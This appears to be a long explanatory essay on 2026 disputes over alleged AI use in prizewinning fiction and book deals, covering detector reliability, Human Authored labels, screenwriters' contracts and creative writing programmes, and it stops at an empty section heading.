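The Commonwealth Short Story Prize picks a winner from each of five regions and then an overall winner. It drew 7,806 entries in 2026, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. The literary magazine Granta published the regional winners in May, as it had done since 2012.

About a week later, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick posted a screenshot in which Pangram rated the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, as 100% AI-generated. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan finds the kind of rigid symmetry in the story's images that one might expect from a model, but allows that Nazir may simply have written formulaic fiction. Scroll.in reported that Pangram also attributed to AI all of the story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and 88% of the one by Sharon Aruparayil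 of India. In total, Pangram flagged three of the five regional winners.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reviewed the winning stories. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) reports that the foundation discussed the creative process with each writer, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. In June it cleared all five writers, and on 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner. The foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, said it had chosen not to use detectors because their results are inconsistent.

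Nazir said the story drew on memories of a childhood in rural Trinidad. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating into a phone. This gave him only a short stretch of text to work on, so he polished each line before starting the next. That might explain why each line is so heavily worked, though it is unclear whether dictation affects a detector's results.

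Nazir still holds the prize, but Granta has ended its partnership with the foundation. Granta had published the winners without choosing them, and it will no longer enter publishing partnerships that give it no editorial control, according to Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. The foundation has delayed opening the 2027 competition from autumn to January while it strengthens its safeguards, The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reports.

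### The Prix Goncourt and Rowohlt

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian author, won the French retailer Fnac's fiction prize with *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"). People accused him the same day of using AI to write the novel. In October the book lost its place on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award.

Orélien denied that AI had generated any of the novel's sentences, but said he had used it for research. He also admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, decided on 14 October to keep selling the novel, according to *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid AI dispute* (2026) from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. Within days, Orélien had stopped gathering evidence that he wrote the book himself, and sales had slowed, according to Entangled Text's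 *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026).

Boréal dropped him on 21 October. An outside review had reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working files, meaning stored details such as a file's creation date and the software used to make it. Yu notes in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the publisher still did not know how much AI he had used. Boréal thought there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026). Such signs may show that AI software handled a file, but not necessarily whether it drafted a chapter or corrected the spelling.

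The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled an edition of the same novel planned for spring 2027, so its decision is part of the Goncourt dispute rather than a separate case. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the publisher cited undisclosed use of generative AI. That requires less proof than a claim that AI wrote the book, because an author can use AI without telling the publisher and still write every sentence. Orélien's admitted plagiarism gave both publishers another reason to doubt him, but it isn't evidence that he used AI.

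### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October with "The Blue Fighter", about a family that suffers after the father gives up his profession to build fish tanks. Days later, Vauhini Vara, the novelist who had competed against a model trained on her books, reported in The Atlantic that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated. She also ran earlier Caine winners and other writing by Kundizeza through the detector. She called "The Blue Fighter" "maudlin and full of tired tropes".

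Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work. In allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026), he traces it to a residency in Ghana, where he read Vangile Gantsho's poem "my father's hands" and decided to write about his own father leaving accounting. He adds that he didn't write the story with the prize in mind, so he had no motive to cheat. This defence is weak, because people can use AI without hoping to win anything, but his account of the story's origin gave the prize's organisers details they could check.

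The trustees found no evidence that AI had produced the story and upheld the award on 11 November. The Caine Prize's *Press* page says that the review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four Word documents, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The work ran from April to June 2025 and involved much communication with the poet.

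These records support Kundizeza, but they can't prove where every sentence came from. Metadata can show that someone worked on a document for several weeks, but that person could still have pasted or retyped text from elsewhere. The correspondence may be better evidence, since someone not yet accused would have had little reason to stage it. The published findings do not explain why Pangram flagged the story.

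### *Donde el agua trabaja*

On 23 October the Spanish newspaper El País reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged 99% of *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prizewinning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, as AI-generated. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) reports that Pangram also flagged 97% of his answers in an interview, 80% of an essay about his writing process and 84% of the Instagram post in which he denied using AI.

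The Mexican publisher Almadía, which had given the novel its award, confirmed on 6 November that it would still publish the book after examining "materials provided by the author". It did not say what the materials were. Tipismana Urbano, a Peruvian writer with family from the regions where the novel is set, finds it hard to believe that the author wrote it without AI.

The other scores don't settle the matter, though they look damning. Silva Rojas may use AI for nearly everything he writes, or his ordinary style may mislead the detector every time. Testing his writing from before chatbots existed would help to separate these explanations, because if Pangram flagged that too, the detector would be at fault.

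### What a detector score proves

A detector measures how closely a text resembles known AI writing, but it has no record of how the text was written. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite short excerpts from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. The clearest sign of AI was a more varied vocabulary. The model often used "remarked" or "responded" where the novelists wrote "said". The best software classified 98% of excerpts correctly from single words alone. But some human writers also avoid "said", so a detector could mistake their work for AI writing.

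Detectors also differ greatly in quality. After the El País report, some writers shared screenshots of a detector flagging the first page of *Frankenstein* as AI. Tipismana Urbano points out that the screenshots came from TextGuard, which, according to an AFP investigation, labels human text as AI and then charges the user to "humanize" it. Other writers published AI text that Pangram had labeled as human. These false negatives are little evidence of how often Pangram labels human text as AI (false positives), which is the error that harms innocent authors.

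Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.009% and a false negative rate of 0.37% for English text. If AI had written 10% of the 7,806 Commonwealth prize entries, or about 781 stories, then at those rates Pangram would flag about 778 of them and, on average, less than one of the 7,025 human stories.

More generally, if *a* is the share of entries written by AI, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, then the share of flagged entries that humans wrote is *f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*a*]. The table shows how this share changes if the detector wrongly flags more human stories than its developers report, with the false negative rate held at 0.37%.

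| Share of entries written by AI | Human share of flagged entries if *f* = 0.009% | If *f* = 0.1% | If *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |

If AI entries are rare, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of human-written stories could still flag as many of them as AI-written ones. Nobody knows how common AI entries are at prizes that ban them. Yu reports that in 2026 the organisers of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows AI, counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created.

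The stated error rates may not hold for every kind of writing. They are for English, but Orélien wrote in French and Silva Rojas in Spanish. With a false positive rate of 0.009%, Pangram would almost never wrongly flag three of five winning stories. Either the Commonwealth Foundation's review missed some use of AI, or Pangram's error rate is far higher for some literary fiction than its developers report.

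Earlier winners provide a partial test of whether the detector is biased against these writers. A researcher at Pangram said that none of the winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI work. There have been five winners a year since 2012, so that covers about 65 stories from the same regions. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such stories would have less than a 4% chance of flagging none of the 65, while one that wrongly flagged 1% would have about a 50% chance. The test therefore makes a large bias unlikely but can't rule out a small one. It is also not fully independent, because the result comes from the company that makes the detector, which may have trained it on some of the same stories.

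A flag from Pangram justifies asking an author questions, but it is a poor reason on its own to withdraw a prize, since an innocent author has no way to rebut a percentage score.

### The case against trusting a machine, and against trust alone

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told Vara that if someone accused a winner, she would "want proof that does not come from a machine." According to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026), Wakatama planned to approach Kundizeza with compassion and presume he was honest. If she asked him whether he was telling the truth and he said yes, she would believe him, "especially because the accusers are not coming from amongst our own people".

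Presuming that writers are honest protects innocent ones from having to refute detection software whose reasoning nobody can examine. But a dishonest writer would also claim to have written the work, and juries sometimes give prizes to AI-generated writing without knowing it. Yu lists a 2023 Chinese science fiction competition whose organiser hid an AI-generated story among the entries. The judges gave it a second prize, although about 90 of the roughly 200 entries won prizes. In 2025 a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize from the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said AI had generated most of it, and AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition.

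The Caine Prize did much more than take Kundizeza's word. Metadata comes from a machine, as a detector's result does, but it records the history of a particular document, while a detector compares the finished text with other texts. For 2027, the prize will require AI declarations from publishers that submit stories and from shortlisted writers. A dishonest writer can still sign a declaration, but a false one would give the prize clearer grounds for withdrawing an award.

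### Suspicion of African writers

*Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza's case led people on social media to ask whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian novelist who lost a large American book deal that summer, had already complained of an assumption that when a Black writer's work attracts attention, it "could not possibly be their own".

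Such unfairness could come from the software. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, and links to Stanford research on writing by non-native English speakers. That 2023 research tested older detectors, so it doesn't show that Pangram has the same fault.

It could also come from whom people choose to check. Even a detector that was equally accurate for everyone would flag more African writers if journalists ran it mainly on African prizes. Testing every past winner of the Caine Prize, as Vara did, is fairer than testing one, but it leaves out comparable prizes in Britain and the United States. Until somebody tests those in the same way, we can't tell from the list of disputed authors whether African and Caribbean writers use AI more often or are just checked more often.

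Kejera notes that accusers also cited stereotypes about African life "common among outsiders" as evidence against "The Blue Fighter". Such stereotypes are weak evidence of AI, since an African writer can use a familiar plot or write for foreign readers. But a prejudiced accuser can still be right about a particular text. Tipismana Urbano complains that many intellectuals in Latin America avoided the question of whether Silva Rojas had used AI by dismissing the report on him as racism.

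### What the disputes do to judges' authority

Prizes matter to writers because experienced readers choose the winners. Farook (2026) reports in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that when the allegations against the Commonwealth winners first appeared, the foundation said it had a duty to respect its independent judges' choices. At least seven people had read each winning story. Louise Doughty, who chaired the panel, continued to praise Nazir's story as original, poetic and deeply moving. Seven readings are good evidence that people admired a story, but the readers were judging its quality rather than whether AI had written it.

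People may be poor at recognizing AI writing. In the experiment with detective novels, 119 people had ninety seconds to say which of two excerpts came from AI, and they were right in 297 of 595 attempts (49.9%), no better than chance. The excerpts were only about a hundred words long and the participants don't appear to have been editors or prize judges, so the experiment doesn't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that people who read closely for a living perform at chance. It does suggest that a quick look at a page is a bad way to decide whether a writer used AI.

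In response to these disputes, the Caine Prize is preparing guidance for judges on how to assess and raise concerns about AI, so their job now includes considering authorship as well as merit. Granta instead wants its own editors to control what it publishes.

Suspicion has also affected writers whom nobody accused. Some critics of Nazir's story said it had won because the Commonwealth Prize favours "formulaic" postcolonial fiction that a bot could easily generate. Kejera, whose story was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, wrote that the thought of having succeeded for the same reason "haunted me". Kejera reread every winning story since 2012 and found shared techniques, such as fragmentation, but no formula. Kejera also found that the stories got to the point within two paragraphs, and attributes this to first readers having to get through hundreds of entries quickly. Kejera's doubt about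 whether an honour from years earlier still meant anything is a clear example of identity threat.

### The burden of proving authorship

Falade's case shows how much a writer can lose when people question how a manuscript was written. Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had reportedly won a $2.4 million deal for two crime novels with Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, after fourteen publishers bid. On 29 July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript. One of them, Marc Gerald, said the agency had questioned Falade about AI before the sale but could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed.

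Falade denies that AI wrote the book. He said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about its development. He also said he had run an AI model on his own computer only for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. "No one asked me anything," he said of the rumours. The agency hadn't run a detector, but some trade publications said they had.

SmarterArticles argues that the manuscript "failed to be provable", and suggests that publishers insist on proof because American copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship. That is a plausible motive for a publisher paying millions, although Falade's agents gave his changing account as their reason. Proof of authorship is hard to separate from trust in the author here, because drafts persuade only people who believe they are genuine.

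Other authors have produced similar evidence. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Demands for such evidence favour writers who work on paper or keep every version, and are especially hard on those who wrote the work years ago on a computer they no longer own.

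Answering an accusation takes a writer's time and attention even when the writer is cleared. When he won, Kundizeza said on the Caine Prize's *2026 Winner* page that the award gave him "a little more belief" that he could keep making room for life as a writer. He then spent a month under investigation. After the prize cleared him, he said that he was relieved, that the inquiry "was not necessary in the first place" and that he would continue writing. His statements show that he felt wronged, but not that he had lost confidence in his work.

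Dancey-Downs predicts that the stigma of an accusation will be hard to lose whether or not the author used AI, and compares it to a scarlet letter. So far, Nazir and Kundizeza have kept their prizes and Silva Rojas has kept his publisher, while Falade has lost his deal and Orélien has lost two publishers. It is too early to know whether editors will hesitate over the next book by an author whom a prize has cleared. Such hesitation would be hard to document because rejected authors seldom learn the real reason.

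### Changing style to avoid suspicion

Writers who want to avoid accusations can find plenty of advice about what to cut. The Week lists supposed signs of AI, including the word "delve", frequent em dashes and vague praise such as "quietly powerful". A report on Falade's manuscript counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences built on "not X, but Y". These counts mean very little without a comparison. In an 80,000-word novel, 46 em dashes would be about one every 1,700 words, and many novelists use more.

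There is little evidence yet that many careful writers have given up such habits, though it is easy to predict that they will. The closest documented examples are about originality. One of the MFA-trained writers reread their own work for qualities that a model couldn't mimic, and Vara expected to revise her novel more critically after a model imitated it. Both were reacting to how well AI can write, not trying to get past a detector.

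Avoiding the listed signs would also offer limited protection. Pangram bases its result on more than a few words or punctuation marks, so deleting every em dash may not change it. Deleting them might satisfy suspicious readers, but people who use AI can do the same. Nazir asked a journalist whether people now believe that writing "can't be that polished unless AI wrote it". If enough judges came to believe this, honest writers would have a reason to polish their sentences less.

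## Collective responses: labels, contracts and sanctions among writers

An author accused of using AI has to reconstruct how they wrote a book, sometimes years later. Writers' organisations now let authors declare on the cover in advance that a person wrote the text. Screenwriters have put limits on AI into their union contract. Other writers have petitioned publishers, or publicly shamed colleagues who once worked with an AI company. All of them are trying to define who counts as a professional writer, and they disagree about whom to exclude.

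### The Human Authored label

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored logo for members in January 2025. In early 2026 it opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States, wherever the author lives. Members register books for free, and others pay $10 a title. Unpublished manuscripts qualify too, so a debut novelist can certify a book before sending it to agents.

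The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* requires people to have written all but a minimal amount of the text. A spelling or grammar checker may correct words, but AI may not rewrite whole sentences. AI may also suggest a title or compile an index. Authors can't put the Human Authored logo on an AI-generated cover.

The Authors Guild has tightened its guidance on using AI to plan a book. When it expanded the scheme, it accepted brainstorming, outlining and any other use of AI that didn't generate text. It now accepts brainstorming and outlining "only at a very high level", and says that using AI to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the scheme. The guidance therefore now concerns who had the ideas as well as who wrote the sentences. But the formal definition still covers only the text, so it is unclear whether a novelist who took a plot from a chatbot but wrote every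 word would lose the logo.

The Authors Guild verifies authors' identities and has them sign a licence agreement stating that the work is human-written. It doesn't check how they wrote the book, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test for AI text. Each title gets a number in a public database, and the guild asks readers and authors to report misuse. A false claim breaches the licence and infringes the guild's trademark. Authors can normally certify only ten titles a year, while Coral Hart reportedly produced twenty times that many novels in one year. Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* wrongly says that authors submit their work for third-party verification, when the third party checks only their identities.

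By the time of the expansion, over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to the guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger. That is about one for every 800 books published in the United States in 2025 alone, so shoppers can infer almost nothing from a missing logo.

### The same logo in Britain and Canada

The Society of Authors launched a British version in March 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. The table compares their main rules and early take-up.

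| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Any author of an eligible book | Members only | Members only |
| Which books | Any date | 2020 onwards | 2020 onwards, one author only |
| AI help with planning | High-level brainstorming and outlining | Brainstorming, research | Brainstorming, research, outlining |
| Take-up | Over 3,000 authors by early 2026 | Over 1,400 authors by September 2026 | Nearly 100 authors by the morning after launch |

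*Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) gives the British figure and reports that these authors had registered more than 2,000 books. If the society still has about 12,500 members, as it did in 2024, roughly one in nine has joined. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* lists the permitted uses of AI in Britain.

The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows research, brainstorming, outlining and "any other use that does not generate text". So a Canadian who got a plot from a chatbot and then wrote the whole novel appears to qualify, while an American who did the same would go against the spirit of the scheme. Readers who see the logo on both books have no way to know about this difference. The Canadian union won't advise authors on doubtful cases. It tells them they are making a legal declaration about their own process and must decide for themselves.

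Austrian publishers called an AI-free sticker unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A separate organisation, Books By People, certifies books through publishers as well as authors.

### Whether a promise is enough

John Degen, who helped set up the Canadian scheme, says one of the first questions he received was how the union would verify that authors used the label honestly. In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), he replies that his own declaration is a promise to readers and "not about proof". He has years of drafts to support it but does not want to have to produce them. He also objects to people who feed prizewinners' work into detectors, and thinks they are partly motivated by prejudice and professional jealousy.

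The Authors Guild answers with a comparison to book contracts, in which every author promises the publisher that the work is original. No publisher verifies this first, and both sides rely on the author's liability if the promise is false. The comparison is only partly fair, because AI-generated text usually has no original to set beside it, as a plagiarized text does. To win a case, the guild would probably need drafts, a witness or records from an AI company.

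The logo costs honest and dishonest authors the same, so only the risk of a penalty makes lying more expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the logo brought a dishonest author an extra $500 and getting caught cost $20,000. The author would come out ahead on average if the chance of getting caught was below 2.5%. Enforcement therefore depends on finding a reasonable share of false claims.

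Still, an author who doesn't tell readers about using AI might hesitate to lie about it in a legal document, so the label may deter such authors even if the guild rarely catches anyone.

Others think the rules are too lax. James Folta, writing for Lit Hub, was disappointed by the exceptions for brainstorming and outlining, which he saw as a concession to publishing executives who want AI in their workflows. He would have preferred a stricter rule, even if only "as a demonstration of values". Such a rule would be easier to explain to readers but even harder to check, because discussing a plot with a chatbot leaves no trace in the finished book.

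### Whether readers value the label

Registrations measure how much authors want the label, but they don't show whether readers want it. Experiments have had mixed results on whether readers think less of a story when they believe AI contributed to it.

Most human-written books carry no label, so the most relevant comparison for the Human Authored logo is between a human label and no label. In the study of about 250 readers of short fiction, stories with a human label scored highest, those with an AI label came second and unlabelled stories scored lowest, but the differences weren't reliable. If readers were marking stories down for being AI-written, the AI label should have come last, so chance is the simplest explanation for this order. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect the logo to make readers enjoy a book more.

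Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a story could still affect what readers buy. In the experiment with six short stories, readers often rated the AI stories more highly but valued human authorship more. Some people may pay to support a human author, just as others pay extra for fair-trade coffee that tastes the same. In the experiment on computer games, by contrast, buyers paid more for the AI's games even when they knew who had designed each one. But people seldom buy a simple game to find out how its designer sees the world, whereas some buy novels for that reason.

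A bookseller could test directly whether the logo increases sales by showing it to a random half of the people who view a book online and comparing how many in each half buy the book. Any increase might not last, because a logo has less effect on buyers as more books carry it, or after one well-publicised fraud.

### The screenwriters' contract

Screenwriters were the first large group of writers to win contractual limits on AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Its members then approved a new contract with 99% of the vote, according to LPM's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023).

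The 2023 contract says that AI is not a writer and that text it generates doesn't count as source material. A screenwriter who adapts existing material can receive less credit, and fewer rights in the story, than one who writes an original story. Without the rule, a studio could generate a rough story, hand it to a screenwriter and treat the result as an adaptation. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text. It can't require writers to use AI, but they may choose to if the studio agrees.

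These contract terms protect writers' pay and credit but don't require them to write without AI. A screenwriter who drafts dialogue with a chatbot could lose a Human Authored label but keep every protection in the contract. The terms also left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI, though the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

The 2026 contract keeps these protections and adds a little on training. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial system must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, according to the WGA's summary. The summary lists no right to refuse a licence and no guaranteed payment. In 2026 the union mainly aimed to rescue its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. Members approved the contract with 90.38% of the vote, according to the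 WGA (2026). It runs until May 2030, which is a long wait for the next negotiation if AI systems improve as quickly as they have since 2023.

### Clauses in book contracts

American novelists are mostly self-employed and can't bargain collectively in the same way, so each author or agent has to ask for terms. The young adult novelist Rioghnach Robinson told NPR that by mid-2025 many book contracts contained clauses meant to keep the book out of AI training data (Veltman, 2025, *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*). A well-known author can presumably insist on such a clause more easily than a debut novelist with one offer.

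Other clauses restrict the author. The Austrian model contract requires authors to disclose AI use, and Clarkesworld requires contributors to confirm that they used none. Such clauses make it easier for a publisher to cancel a book over undisclosed AI use, as Rowohlt did, so authors have reason to want a precise definition of AI use. Under a vague clause, a novelist who ran a grammar checker over the manuscript could breach the contract unknowingly.

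### The 2025 open letter

On 27 June 2025, more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff, Dennis Lehane and R.F. Kuang, published an open letter to the five largest American publishers and all the others. They asked publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines". The letter, printed in Lit Hub's *Against AI*, proposes seven pledges. Two concern AI-written books, including books under invented authors' names. Three would protect publishing staff, so that a copy editor, for example, would keep editing rather than correct an AI's edits. The other two cover book design and audiobook narration.

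The writers gave several reasons: AI companies had trained models on their books without consent or payment, and a model can't know what it is to "bleed, or starve, or love". The writers also felt a duty to keep room for newcomers.

The detailed pledges are narrower than the opening demand, because both pledges on AI-written books apply only to AI built on work taken from authors. A publisher could keep both and still release novels written by a model trained only on licensed books. Many of the signatories would surely object to that too, since their argument about human experience does not depend on copyright.

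More than 1,100 people added their names to the letter within a day. Robinson, one of the organisers, said it had become more urgent because judges had ruled that week in favour of Anthropic and Meta in cases about training on books, and publishers would have to protect authors if the courts wouldn't. NPR asked all five large publishers for a response, and only Simon & Schuster replied before the deadline. It said it took the concerns seriously and was protecting its authors' intellectual property. Its reply addressed the copyright complaint but none of the seven pledges.

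Sixteen months later, bestselling authors complained to Wired about large publishers "forcing AI tools into the workflow", in The A.V. Club's words. The complaints it described were about marketing copy, revisions and office work, not novels generated to replace authors. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman argues in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* (Friedman, 2026) that online panic bears little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishers. She may be right about AI-generated novels but underestimate how much authors dislike the smaller uses.

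### A charter that lasted a week

In October 2026 the Society of Authors and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries, seeking agreement on acceptable uses of AI instead of a ban. Publishers, agents and prize bodies that signed would pledge to use generative AI only transparently, responsibly and ethically, according to Davis (2026) in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*. Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier supported the charter. Chevalier said the book world had "a big problem with our relationship to AI" and called the charter a step towards transparency.

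A week later, Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* that the Society of Authors had withdrawn from its own charter to give itself time to hear members' concerns. The chief executive, Anna Ganley, had already issued a clarifying statement, according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*. The novelist KJ Charles said she wrote her post about the charter, *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, "more in anger than in sorrow".

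The Society of Authors' *AI Charter feedback form* asked members whether such a pledge had any value in principle, and gave removing "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change. Some members had probably objected to the idea that anyone can ethically use a model trained on their books without permission. They would see rules for using it well as accepting that its use can be ethical. Supporters can reply that publishers are using AI anyway, and that authors are better off knowing how publishers use it.

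### The backlash against the Google study

Writers have also punished one another without any formal rules. In 2022 Google recruited 13 professional writers, including the science fiction author Ken Liu and the novelist Robin Sloan, to try Wordcraft, a text editor connected to its language model LaMDA. Each had eight weeks to write a short story. The resulting paper, *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), explains that they could use the tool however they liked. At least one used none of the text it generated. Google published the stories alongside the paper, and for four years few people seem to have minded.

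On 6 August 2026 Lily Lachance, an author who calls herself an "anti-gen-AI absolutist", posted a link to the study on Bluesky. She accused the 13 writers who took part of "helping legitimize the plagiarism machine" and said she would never read them again. Others threatened boycotts and circulated lists of names, and some called the group "The Shameful 13", according to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study*.

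The critics mainly accused the writers of helping a company develop a product that was built on other authors' work and could replace them. They also argued that the participants must have known something was wrong, because the paper describes several as seriously concerned about where Wordcraft's suggestions came from. One participant, Allison Parrish, had searched the web for Wordcraft's sentences to make sure they weren't plagiarised.

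Eugenia Triantafyllou, a Greek author of speculative fiction, replied that she had joined before ChatGPT existed and hadn't known the model was trained on copyrighted material. Google had presented Wordcraft to her as a "story editor", and she expected something like the older programs that invent fantasy names. "Very naive of me tbh," she told Engadget. She said she hadn't used AI to write her stories and would never join such a study today. Another participant, Talabi, said the project left him with a deep hatred of language models: "I saw how the sausage was made and rejected it." A third, who asked not to be named, said Google hadn't explained how the technology worked or who else was taking part.

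The paper supports the critics less than they think. It shows that several participants worried about copying, but not that all 13 did, or that any of them knew what Google had trained the model on. Telling the researchers was also a reasonable response to that worry. Lincoln Michel, a science fiction author who teaches creative writing, remembers that most people weren't paying attention to language models in 2022. As late as November 2023, The New Yorker published a story that Sheila Heti had written with a language model, and the response was roughly neutral.

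Vajra Chandrasekera, a novelist and former editor at Strange Horizons, took a middle position. He thought taking part had obviously been a mistake, and that people could already see the problems in 2022, but he didn't blame the writers "as long as they're not still pro-AI". Judging writers by their current views is more lenient than a permanent boycott, but it still excludes participants who found the tool interesting and haven't changed their minds.

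Engadget reports threats and insults but no cancelled contracts or measured loss of sales, so it is hard to say how much the backlash harmed anyone. Liu and Sloan rarely use social media and may hardly have noticed it. A less established writer who depends on the goodwill of other writers and small magazines would have more to fear.

### Who pays for a strict boundary

Writers can punish only the AI use they know about. The 13 were easy to find because they had worked under their own names in a published study. Hart, who uses models to draft whole novels, publishes under pen names to avoid being identified and advises others to keep quiet. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI, while acknowledging that many fear being falsely accused. Authors will find this hard if admitting to a small experiment can provoke as much anger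 as generating a book. Most of the AI users in BookBub's survey were already not disclosing their use to readers.

The anger may still do some good, as Lachance and her supporters could argue, because newer writers learn from it what their colleagues expect, and some may be put off starting to use AI. But it is likely to deter mainly those who care most about other writers' opinion. Someone who generates romances for profit and belongs to no writers' group loses little when other writers disapprove.

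A strict boundary also excludes some writers who rely on AI for reasons other than speed. The fantasy novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome, who has AI write first drafts, couldn't honestly register a book under any of the three schemes. The rules don't shut out disabled writers in general, since dictation software records the writer's own words and should be acceptable. The exclusion does limited harm while the logo is rare and optional. If prizes or bookshops began to require it, the harm would be much greater and would extend to Canadian co-authors and British writers who haven't joined the Society of Authors.

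An alternative is to label the AI-generated books. The Authors Guild supports this and has campaigned for a disclosure law since 2023. Amazon already asks authors to declare AI-generated text and could show shoppers their answers. Other writers would then not have to certify themselves, and a label describing what the AI had done could distinguish the fantasy novelist's edited drafts from a book that nobody had read before uploading it. But Amazon would still depend on authors to tell the truth, and they would have more reason to lie once shoppers could see their answers.

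## Creative writing degrees and the training of new writers

Unions and writers' organisations mostly make rules for people who already publish, while universities have to decide what counts as a student's own work. MFA programmes choose applicants largely on writing samples, and students then spend two or three years commenting on each other's drafts. Language models can now write both the samples and the comments.

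### What a creative writing degree offers

Students learn mainly in workshops, where a group reads a classmate's story and works through its problems together, as Literary Hub's *Who Are MFA Workshops Really For?* (2026) describes. Boston University tells applicants that their small group will "become quite close". Classmates can also be useful contacts, since some go on to edit magazines or teach.

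A funded place also gives students time to write. According to its *MFA Admissions* page, UMass Amherst offers students who teach three undergraduate writing courses a year free tuition, most of the cost of health insurance and a stipend of about $29,556 for 2025–26. The stipend is more than the median full-time American author earned from writing and related work in 2022. The funding can last for six semesters, and students leave with teaching experience that helps them apply for academic jobs.

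Such places are scarce. The University of Arizona receives about 500 applications a year for about five places, so getting in is already a mark of distinction.

### How programmes shaped American fiction

The United States had no creative writing programmes as recently as the 1930s but had hundreds by 2009, according to *The Program Era* (McGurl, 2009), a literary history of the change. McGurl says most serious American writers now hold a degree from such a programme and teach in one. The claim is limited to "serious" writers because romance and crime novelists can build a career without the degree. Writers worried that workshops would make everyone sound alike, and many saw themselves as outsiders, but they also wanted steadier pay than writing could provide.

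McGurl nevertheless defends the programmes. In an interview with Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, he objects to treating schools merely as tools of standardisation. One of his examples is Ken Kesey, the counterculture novelist who studied at Stanford under Wallace Stegner. The two men "basically hated each other", but McGurl thinks their relationship was productive.

In *Get a Real Degree*, a review of McGurl's book for the London Review of Books, the critic Elif Batuman explains that McGurl reads "find your voice" as advice to find someone else's. The white novelist William Styron did this when he narrated *The Confessions of Nat Turner* in the voice of the leader of a slave rebellion. On this reading, creative writing programmes have long rewarded writers for performing a voice, which fine-tuned models also do well.

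Batuman accepts that programmes shaped postwar American fiction more than anything else did, but she dislikes much of the result and complains that it shows little knowledge of older literature. Kesey, for instance, seemed to think he had invented the narrator who is also a character in the story, a device novelists had used for centuries. Members of a workshop can easily make the same mistake, because they can only judge a story's originality against what they have read.

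### Imitation as a stage of learning

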